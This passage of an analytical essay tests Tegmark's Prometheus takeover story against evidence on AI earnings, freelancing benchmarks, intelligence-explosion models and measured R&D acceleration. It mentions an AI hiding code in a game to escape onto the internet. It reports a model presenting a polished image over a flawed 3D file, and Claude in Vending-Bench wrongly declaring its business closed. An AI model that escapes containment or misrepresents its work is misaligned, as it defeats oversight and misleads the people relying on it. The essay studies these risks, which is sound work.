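Once they have exhausted Mechanical Turk, their first thought is the stock market. Tegmark gives two reasons against it. After a crash the year before, regulators have restricted trading in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and this limits what the team can do. The team also expects to earn much more by selling its own products, even though Prometheus would easily beat other investors. Share trading has a further drawback that Tegmark leaves out. Somebody has to take the other side of every trade, and a trader with a very large stake pushes prices in the wrong direction by buying and selling. (Later in the story,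 investment firms find that their trading programs have stopped working because someone keeps outsmarting them, so the team may have come back to the idea.)

Computer games look better. The team thinks Prometheus could make an addictive game in a day, using $1 million of computing. The real game *Skyrim* grossed over $400 million in its first week in 2011, and they assume a more modest $250 million for theirs. That would double their stake eight times in eight days, a return of about 3% an hour. They hope to reach $10 billion before long by developing a suite of other games each day.

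The 3% could apply only to the first game. To do as well with the whole $250 million, the team would have to take in about $62 billion over the next eight days, as much as about 150 games selling like *Skyrim* at once.

A security specialist on the team rejects games for a different reason. A game needs full use of the player's computer, and Prometheus could hide code in it that lets Prometheus escape onto the internet. The programs for Mechanical Turk can run in a sealed environment because their inputs and outputs are limited. A transcription program, for example, only takes in a recording and returns text. The team rules out most other software for the same security reason, though Tegmark puts that market at hundreds of billions of dollars. It settles on films because they are valuable, digital and easy for people to understand.

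### Checking the sums

Money that doubles every eight hours doubles three times a day, so it grows eightfold each day. The hourly growth factor is the eighth root of two, about 1.09, which is where the 9% comes from.

At $1 million a day, the team makes a profit of about $333,000 in each eight-hour cycle. Since a dollar of computing brings in two dollars, it must spend about $333,000 per cycle. Two days earlier, or six doublings, it needed only about $5,200, so if it reached its ceiling on Sunday evening, it could have started with that much on Friday evening.

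Tegmark's timetable is a little tighter. The team has spent most of Sunday's $1 million by the time it watches the film that night, so it must have reached the ceiling by about midnight on Saturday, after three or four doublings. It would then have started with $20,000 to $40,000, which a research team at a technology company could still cover from its budget.

Growth slows sharply once the team starts selling films:

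| Period | Income per day at the end | Implied time to double |
|---|---|---|
| First weekend, Mechanical Turk | $1 million | 8 hours |
| Next five weeks, streaming | $10 million | About 10 days |
| Next two months, streaming | $100 million | About 18 days |

(The Mechanical Turk figure is profit and the streaming figures are revenue, but the team makes its films for almost nothing, so the comparison is fair enough.)

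A hundred million dollars a day is $36.5 billion a year. That is about a tenth of Alphabet's 2024 revenue and roughly 0.03% of a world economy of $120 trillion. To earn half of the world's income, the Omega Team would have to double its income nearly eleven more times. At one doubling every 18 days, this would take six and a half months, and the team would be economically dominant within a year of starting. It would take more than five years if income doubled every six months, and almost eleven years if it doubled annually.

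Tegmark doesn't say which, because he stops giving revenue figures at $100 million a day. He offers one more clue when he writes that the poorest half of the world's people earned about 4% of global income before Prometheus, so the team's companies could win their votes by sharing a modest fraction of profits. In a $120 trillion economy, 4% is $4.8 trillion. Raising those people's incomes by a tenth would cost $480 billion a year, thirteen times the streaming business's annual revenue. If "a modest fraction" means 10%, the companies need annual profits of $4.8 trillion. The story's figures cover the growth from a few thousand dollars to a large media company, but not the much harder growth from there to a business that can outspend governments.

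### Mechanical Turk was too small

The first step also has a problem, because the real Mechanical Turk could not have paid the team $1 million a day. Amazon never said how much money passed through the site. Guarino's *How Many Full-Time Mechanical Turks Work for Amazon?* reports that Panos Ipeirotis, a business professor at New York University, analysed it for four years and could only narrow the total to between $10 million and $150 million a year. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *World Bank sees huge opportunities in online outsourcing* cites a World Bank study that put Mechanical Turk and its competitor CrowdFlower together at about $120 million a year, or 80% of all such work.

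The team's profit comes to $365 million a year. Half of what customers pay for the work pays for computing, so customers would have to spend $730 million a year, about six times the World Bank's figure for both companies.

An estimate based on working hours gives a similar result. NYU Stern's *Professor Panos Ipeirotis' research on Mechanical Turk is included in an excerpt* quotes his estimate that 2,000 to 5,000 people were working on the site at any moment, which amounts to 48,000 to 120,000 hours of work a day. *Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* puts median pay at about $2 an hour, so the workers together would have earned between $35 million and $88 million a year, which is within Ipeirotis's range. To collect $2 million a day from customers at the same rates, Prometheus would have to do a million hours of human work daily, at least eight times as much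 as everyone on the site combined. The site also had few customers. Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* counted 294 of them posting tasks over five days in December 2015.

This mistake slows the plan down without ruining it. If Mechanical Turk accounted for the whole $120 million, and half of the task types accounted for half of the money, the team could collect about $165,000 a day and keep about $82,000. It would hit this ceiling roughly a day sooner than in the story, and would need twelve days instead of one to pay for its first film.

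Tegmark was right that machines would do Mechanical Turk tasks, often without customers knowing. In 2023, researchers in Switzerland found that as many as 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI to complete tasks, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*. These workers were doing on a small scale what the Omega Team does, but they all had access to similar AI, so no single seller collected all the profit.

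It also made the site less useful to customers who wanted data from real people. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* explains that AI companies now tend to buy such data from specialist suppliers that employ vetted experts. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, citing only a regular assessment of its services. AI may not have been the main cause of the closure. Krista Pawloski, who started working on the site in 2008 and wrote about its closure in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, told reporters that it had been in decline for years. She said that Amazon seemed to be investing less in it while other companies attracted its workers.

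The team can earn twice what it spends running the machine only as long as customers pay human prices for work a machine can do. Customers who can rent the same machine have no reason to pay double its running cost.

### Can AI earn money as a freelancer?

Online freelancing, which includes graphic design, programming and report writing, is the obvious next market. In 2013 it was more than ten times as large as microwork, and freelancers earned about $1.9 billion through freelancing sites.

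The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built a test of how much of this work AI can do, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They collected 240 projects, including architecture, video, data analysis and web apps, from experienced freelancers on Upwork. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average price was about $600. An AI receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The test leaves out jobs that require physical labour or direct contact with the client, which probably makes it easier than real freelancing.

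When the test came out in October 2025, the best AI completed 2.5% of the projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, about six times the earlier score. The testers had finished evaluating it on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* points out that even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score of 14.6% would still have been the highest of any AI.

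The improvement came partly from better software around the models. A second AI plays a demanding client, opens the finished files, compares them with the instructions and sends the work back until it is satisfied or the money runs out. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the spending limits as $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. With these limits and the average price of $600, it is possible to estimate roughly whether an AI freelancer would make money:

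| Model | Projects completed to a client's standard | Expected income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |

If Fable 5 always spent its full allowance, it would lose $55 on each project it tried. To double its money as the Omega Team does, it would have to spend less than $48 per project. It may well spend less than its allowance on many projects, but the ones it completes may also pay less than average, in which case it would earn less than the table shows.

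A sensible owner would let the AI accept only the jobs it can do, but these are hard to identify because AI is a poor judge of its own work. When the testers replaced the human judges with an AI, it rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, and the flaws in its actual 3D model were apparent only when someone opened the file. The length of a job doesn't help much either. In programming, jobs that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but 新智元 notes that this pattern does not hold for the freelance projects. An AI that submitted five unacceptable jobs for every good one would also struggle to keep its client ratings, and therefore its customers.

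The newest models do better on parts of a job than on whole jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard for an employee. Someone selling AI work would earn far less than 65% of the full price for completing 65% of a job, because the client would have to either pay a person to finish it or refuse to pay.

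Prometheus avoids most of these difficulties on its first weekend because its tasks are short and have fairly clear answers. Fable 5's score suggests that in 2026 an AI could not move from microtasks to professional work within two days and keep doubling its money, but it is no evidence that current AI would fail at the microtasks.

### Running a shop

Besides doing jobs for other people, an AI might earn money by running a business. It would have to decide what to buy and what to charge over many months, and an early mistake could use up money it needs later.

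*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested AI models by having them run a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run, but in its shortest run it could not get products into the machine. It looked for a support team that did not exist, told an "executive team" that the business was about to collapse, and then declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, Claude sent an emergency email complaining of unauthorised charges. Newer models may be steadier, but the difference between the two runs is still a warning to investors that the same AI can succeed or fail at the same business.

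*Vending-Bench* uses one vending machine, and a separate program does the physical work. *AutoVend* (2026) is harder because the AI manages a network of machines supplied from a shared warehouse. Stock in the warehouse earns nothing until somebody drives it to a machine, and each visit costs money. Four of the five AI agents tested did worse than a conventional program that follows fixed reordering rules, so a shop owner would have had no reason to pay for any of those four.

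The Omega Team does not trust Prometheus to run its business directly, so people buy the advertisements and recruit the staff. This avoids the kind of failure seen in *Vending-Bench*, but the company cannot grow faster than its human employees can work.

### Two hundred million episodes a day

To take in $100 million a day at 49 cents an episode, the team has to sell just over 200 million episodes daily. At 45 minutes each, that is about 150 million hours of viewing. If a typical customer buys two episodes a day, the site needs 100 million daily customers three months after opening. Discounts on whole series raise that number further.

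A popular worldwide service might manage this. Another tenfold increase would require a billion people to buy two episodes a day. After that, better films would not help much, because the team would be running out of viewers with time to watch them. The team could raise its prices, but its low prices are part of the reason people chose its site over the competition.

AI does not yet produce visual work of the standard Tegmark describes, at least in the Remote Labor Index, which includes video and animation projects. In a jewellery task, for example, Fable 5 designed a better ring than earlier models did, but it still looked unprofessional on close inspection. Even so, people are buying a lot of AI-assisted creative work. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production on its platform rose 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell 13%, so customers spent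 about 65% more in total. This makes Tegmark's assumption that cheaper entertainment would find many more buyers look reasonable. However, many competing freelancers share the money spent on Upwork, whereas in Tegmark's story one company receives all of it.

### Full markets and falling prices

A business that doubles its money every eight hours quickly outgrows even a large market. The World Bank study projected that freelancers would earn $4.4 billion online in 2016, or about $12 million a day. If the Omega Team started at $1 million a day and kept its original growth rate, it would take over that entire market in less than 30 hours. A market ten times as large would take only about 27 hours more. At this rate, the size of any one market hardly matters, and growth depends on how quickly the team can enter new ones.

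Competition can slow a seller's growth well before the market is full. Suppose a task pays $2 and costs $1 in computing, and competitors with similar AI offer to do it for $1.50, then $1.10. If the seller matches the $1.10 price, it earns ten cents on each dollar it spends on computing and needs about 58 hours to double its money instead of eight. Over a 48-hour weekend, its money would grow by 77%, while the Omega Team's would grow 64-fold.

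Prices seem to be moving this way for simpler online work. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied almost 2.3 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in late 2022. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports their finding that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Education, work history and client ratings became less useful for predicting who would get a job, while the hourly rate became more useful, and clients moved towards cheaper freelancers. An AI seller could benefit from customers who care less about who does the work, but so could a competitor with a similar AI and a lower price.

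Harder work has held up better. Upwork says freelancers doing complex work with AI earned 45% more than the year before, and *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, found larger budgets for projects involving AI. Both companies make money when freelancers use AI, so they have an incentive to report good results. Still, their results fit the rest of the evidence, because an AI that fails most professional projects leaves plenty of well-paid work for people who know how to use it.

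The Omega Team has no competitors with similar AI because it keeps Prometheus to itself. Real developers mostly rent their models to anyone who pays, which lets customers undercut one another. A developer following Tegmark's plan would have to give up the income from renting out its best model and stay far enough ahead that nobody else could offer a similar one.

Even then, it would run into delays that a better AI cannot easily remove. The team needs five days to open its streaming site after its first film is ready, even though it prepared the website and marketing in advance. New hardware takes up to two years because human engineers have to understand each design and then build it. One of the team's companies has a promising cancer drug in a Phase II trial, where doctors have to treat patients and wait to see whether their tumours shrink.

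## Speed: how one developer could pull ahead

The Omega Team keeps its lead because Prometheus goes from mediocre to brilliant within a day, before any competitor knows it exists. A real developer could pull ahead like this only through an intelligence explosion. Whether the feedback behind such an explosion speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

### A simple model of the loop

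Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the developer's stock of chips stays the same. Software quality doubles when the software can do the same work with half the computing power. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research anyone has done on it doubles.

Each time quality doubles, the AI researchers get twice as much done per month. But each doubling also takes more research than the last, because they have already used the easier ideas. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so doublings keep arriving at the same interval. If r is above 1, it takes less than twice as much, so each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If r is below 1, each one takes longer.

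Each doubling takes exactly 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. With r = 2, that factor is about 0.71. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next three take about 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take about 20 months in total. With r = 0.5, the factor is 2, so the first three doublings take 6, 12 and 24 months, and progress keeps slowing.

The formula breaks down well before the 20 months are up. It makes the tenth doubling last 8 days and the twentieth about six hours, but training an AI from scratch takes months, as Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* Unless training gets shorter too, the doublings cannot become this short. The formula also keeps r constant, although there must be some limit to what software can do with a given set of chips. In *How quick and big would a software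 intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model the distance to that limit, along with r and the jump in research speed when AI first takes over. With a limit, the explosion eventually levels off. It could still be large, since the first five doublings take about 17 months and make the software 32 times as good.

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish this software loop from two others, in which AI designs better chips or helps to produce more of them. Those two depend on factories, so a developer trying to get far ahead of its rivals within months would have to rely mainly on software.

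### Estimates of r

If software quality and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that both have tripled every year, which puts r at 1, on the borderline.

Their paper also lists other estimates of software progress. If research effort still triples every year, these give very different values of r:

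| Estimated improvement in software per year | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | Initial training and later improvements | 1.1 |
| 10 times | Initial training and later improvements | 2.1 |

The top row describes a loop that soon fades, and the bottom row describes one slightly more explosive than the worked example above. Eth and Davidson lean towards the explosive end, concluding that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI has automated the research.

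AI has not yet automated research, so r alone is not enough to tell whether the loop can sustain itself today. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much more research a developer gets from a slightly better model. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, is one point above Opus 4.7. They calculate that if r is 1, each extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

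The best available figure is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. The 9% comes from spreading that fourfold gain over the 16 points, with compounding. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is probably too high. To reach 15% per point, the staff would have to be more than nine times as productive.

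The loop therefore has about three-fifths of the strength it needs. On these figures, if Anthropic stopped adding people and chips, each doubling of its software quality would take about a third longer than the one before. The percentage is probably rising, though. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for the AI-testing nonprofit METR (2026), call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

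### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a developer suddenly had a million AIs doing research, they would all be waiting for the same chips. If a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half on experiments, an AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the project's speed.

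Eth and Davidson accept that experiments take a lot of computing power but argue that there are ways around this. Better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them as research continues.

The key question is how far researchers can replace experiments with thought, for example by choosing more carefully what to test. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could find out by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or twice as much of both. Chips are the bottleneck if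 extra researchers help only when they come with extra chips.

A second objection is that the improvements found so far have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing unless the developer has enough training compute to use them. Suppose a developer has 100 units of training compute and algorithms that can use all of them. If AI researchers then invent algorithms that could use 1,000 units, the developer's models don't improve until it buys more chips. The counterargument is that developers found algorithms suited to large runs because they kept getting more chips, and that a developer limited to its existing chips would have looked for different algorithms.

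AI may also speed up some kinds of improvement but not others. For example, the programs that carry out calculations on a chip might already run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, in which case AI could at most double that. Progress would then speed up briefly and slow again once the remaining problems were ones AI couldn't help with.

People are a bottleneck at Anthropic too. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the company's AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If people answered at once, the agents could do up to five times as much work, provided there were enough chips to run them.

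A better AI would need fewer answers from human researchers. Anthropic compared how well AI and people choose the next step in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

### How much faster Anthropic has become

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4, the "leads" level, in 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

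Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Besides, a company could hand a quarter of its work to AI without getting any faster, for example if people spent the time they saved on checking the results.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

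METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, looking at data on unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Its main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*), but METR thinks the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

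A sustained doubling is therefore likely enough that Anthropic's August statement looks out of date, but METR has not established it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks mostly contain well-defined tasks with easily checked answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

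METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration in the improvement of Anthropic's models, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that most of this help comes from AI assisting people, because AI cannot yet make very significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

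Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but accepted that the redactions made them harder to verify.

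Anthropic's employees give much higher figures than METR does. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, it might not be enough to make the loop sustain itself. If the internal model is, say, 24 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch's index, the gain comes to about 11% per point, short of the 15% needed.

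Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. That assumption is a weak point, since AI can easily write more lines than a task needs, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

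METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data in the coming year. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

### Compared with the stories

*AI 2027* describes OpenBrain's speed with a multiplier, the pace of algorithmic progress with AI's help divided by the pace without it. The multiplier is 1.5 early in 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and about 50 in September. These figures already allow for bottlenecks, so in March OpenBrain's research goes only four times as fast even though the company runs 200,000 copies of an AI that programs better than any person.

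METR's 1.9 covers all of Anthropic's progress, including the part that comes from using more chips, but it can be roughly converted into a figure for algorithms alone. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that each year developers use about 4.5 times as much training compute and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then supply about 42% of the progress. To account for the whole 1.7-fold speed-up, they would have to be improving about 2.7 times as fast as before.

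This is close to OpenBrain's multiplier for January 2027, and it fits Zvi Mowshowitz's view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's result puts reality several months ahead of *AI 2027*. But if the true acceleration is 1.4, which is METR's figure when it includes other developers, the same calculation gives only 1.8. OpenBrain's multiplier also rises from 3 to 50 in eight months, which takes about four doublings. METR's measurements don't show that the next four doublings will be that quick.

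In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 8%. If METR's newer estimate is right, Anthropic has already achieved a good part of that speedup on a similar measure.

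Prometheus's first redesign takes an hour, whereas Anthropic finished training three of its unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October, or about one a month. That makes Prometheus roughly 700 times as fast. Its rounds don't get shorter, though. If it starts as version 1.0 and each whole number is one redesign, the three redesigns after the first take four hours, or 80 minutes each. The explosion in Tegmark's story must therefore come from larger improvements in each round, but he doesn't say how large, so readers cannot work out r.

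### How a head start becomes a gap

A developer three months ahead of its rivals leads them in ability by the progress it made in those three months. This gap stays the same if progress is steady but grows if everyone's progress speeds up, even though the rivals are still three months behind.

The example with r = 2 shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, three months later:

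| Months since the leader started | Leader's software quality | Rival's software quality | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 times |
| 12 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 times |
| 18 | 68 | 14 | 4.9 times |

If software doubled steadily every six months instead, the leader's advantage would always be about 1.4 times. With r below 1, it would shrink.

Rivals can also shorten their delay behind the leader by hiring its staff, reading its papers, copying its methods or stealing its models. To close the gap in ability, they have to reduce their delay faster than progress accelerates. A rival that was six months behind at month 6 would have half the leader's software quality. If it had cut the delay to two months by month 18, it would have less than a third. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent falls further behind OpenBrain in this way even as its delay shrinks.

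The gap cannot grow forever, because the leader eventually runs into the same limits as everyone else. When its progress levels off, a rival three months behind reaches the same level three months later. A takeover therefore depends on what the leader does while the gap is large.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local growth

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could pull far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky thought it could, and compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each split atom causes slightly less than one further split on average but runs away if it causes slightly more. He also pointed out that human brains are only a few times as large as chimpanzees' and have much the same design, yet people can do vastly more with them. He thought a project might likewise need only a few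 important insights to go from weak AI to overwhelming AI.

Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations by different people, who trade with and copy one another. He imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its best productivity tools to itself, uses them to make better tools, and then suddenly takes over one industry after another. He asked whether an investor should believe such a business plan. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had tried something like it in the 1960s with a laboratory that built tools to improve its own work. The laboratory produced important inventions, but others adopted them, and the laboratory did not grow faster than everyone else.

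Today's AI developers resemble UberTool in that they use their best models internally before selling them. General-purpose models that improve at many tasks at once also fit Yudkowsky's picture better than a collection of separate tools would. But he thought a small project might be enough, whereas the industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing infrastructure. Several companies are also using AI to speed up their research at the same time. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August.

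Anthropic's reason for its redactions also supports Hanson's argument. If knowing how Anthropic became faster would help other developers do the same, then its advantage depends partly on ideas that could leak, and a rival would gain a lot by copying them.

### How close the rivals are

By Epoch AI's count, the lead in AI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Developers release models at different times, and a new model often takes the lead immediately. The frequent changes suggest that the gap between the best developers is smaller than the progress each makes from one release to the next.

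The lead was still changing in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one widely used index, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports.

Stanford HAI (2026) compares developers on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic led with a score of 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means people would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53% of the time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 1,424, so Anthropic would win about 61% of votes against it.

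Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a good indication of how long the leaders' abilities stay exclusive. The gap between the best of these and the best closed model is still small, but it grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

A serious weakness of these comparisons is that they cover only released models. Among those models, Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. METR's figure of 1.9 includes several models that only Anthropic could use, and the acceleration is much harder to see without them. At 14 points a year, a two-month lead amounts to 2.3 points. If the leader's unreleased models improve 1.9 times as fast, the lead amounts to 4.4 points, and customers comparing released products would not notice the difference.

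But rivals also have unreleased models and may have sped up as much as Anthropic or more. METR examined only Anthropic, so its findings cannot show which developer is ahead or by how much.

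## Whether an economic lead grows or fades

A developer might also pull away from its rivals without an intelligence explosion. If it earns more than its rivals, it can buy more chips, serve more customers, learn from how those customers use its AI, and then earn even more. Meanwhile, its rivals copy what it does and build their own data centres. The lead grows if reinvestment moves the developer ahead faster than its rivals can catch up.

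In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model of this contest for RAND, an American policy research organisation. He uses "decisive economic advantage" for a state of competition in which feedback makes an early lead grow instead of fade, until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. The term echoes Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" but covers only economics. A leader with this advantage may be unable or unwilling to coerce anyone.

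### How the model works

The model has a leader and a follower, and it tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much work the AI does), hardware (the computers available to run it) and income. Sytsma measures each gap on a logarithmic scale, so if the leader starts with twice the follower's income, doubling the income gap gives it four times the follower's income, and doubling the gap again gives it 16 times.

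Suppose hardware is scarce, so each side can deploy only as much AI as its computers can run. Suppose also that capital moves quickly, so investment in factories and other equipment follows productivity at once. The income lead is then the sum of the technology lead and the hardware lead, and four numbers decide whether it lasts:

| Symbol | Meaning | "Flywheel" case | "Stable gap" case |
|---|---|---|---|
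| β | How much a lead in deployment adds to the technology lead each year, through learning from use | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| μ | How much an income lead adds to the hardware lead each year, by paying for computers | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| λx | What the technology lead does by itself each year: negative if the follower catches up, positive if AI improves itself | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| λh | The same for the hardware lead | −0.20 | −0.15 |

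The last two columns are example cases that Sytsma constructed. In both, λx is negative, so there is no intelligence explosion. The lead still grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The left side measures how strongly income turns into hardware and hardware into better technology, while the right side measures how strongly the follower catches up. In the flywheel case, the left side is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the right side is −0.20 × (−0.20 + 0.10) = 0.02, so the lead grows. In the stable-gap case, the two sides are 0.01 and 0.015, so the lead shrinks.

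Suppose the leader has a hardware lead of 1. In the flywheel case, learning from the extra use adds 0.9 a year to the technology lead while copying removes 20% of that lead a year, so it settles at 4.5. Income from the technology lead then buys another 0.45 of hardware lead a year. Catch-up removes 0.2 of the hardware lead a year, but income from the extra hardware replaces half of that, so the net loss is only 0.1 and the hardware lead grows. In the stable-gap case, the same hardware supports a technology lead of only 1.33. Income from that lead buys 0.067 of hardware lead a year, which is less than the net loss of 0.1, so the hardware lead shrinks.

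The gaps change slowly in both cases. In the flywheel case, they eventually double about every four and a half years. In the stable-gap case, they take more than 30 years to halve, so a follower could remain behind for a generation even while catching up.

The stable gap also depends on the shortage of hardware. When computers are plentiful, the lead grows if βρ exceeds λxλz, where ρ is how strongly better technology increases deployment and λz is how quickly the deployment lead would fade by itself. In Sytsma's numbers for this case, βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is 0.0225, so the leader pulls ahead until it runs out of chips. The follower starts to catch up only after that.

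It is hard to say how near real economies are to the threshold. Sytsma chose the range for μ to match extra AI investment of 0.3% to 10% of national income a year, from roughly the level of cloud spending in 2025 to a wartime effort. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI investment in 2026 at close to $1 trillion, or about 3% of US output. If all of it were counted as American, μ would be about 0.03, and the lead would grow only if β were above 0.6, assuming the catch-up rates from the stable-gap case. Nobody has measured β, and Sytsma let it vary from 0 to 1 because he had no evidence for a narrower range.

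### The simulations

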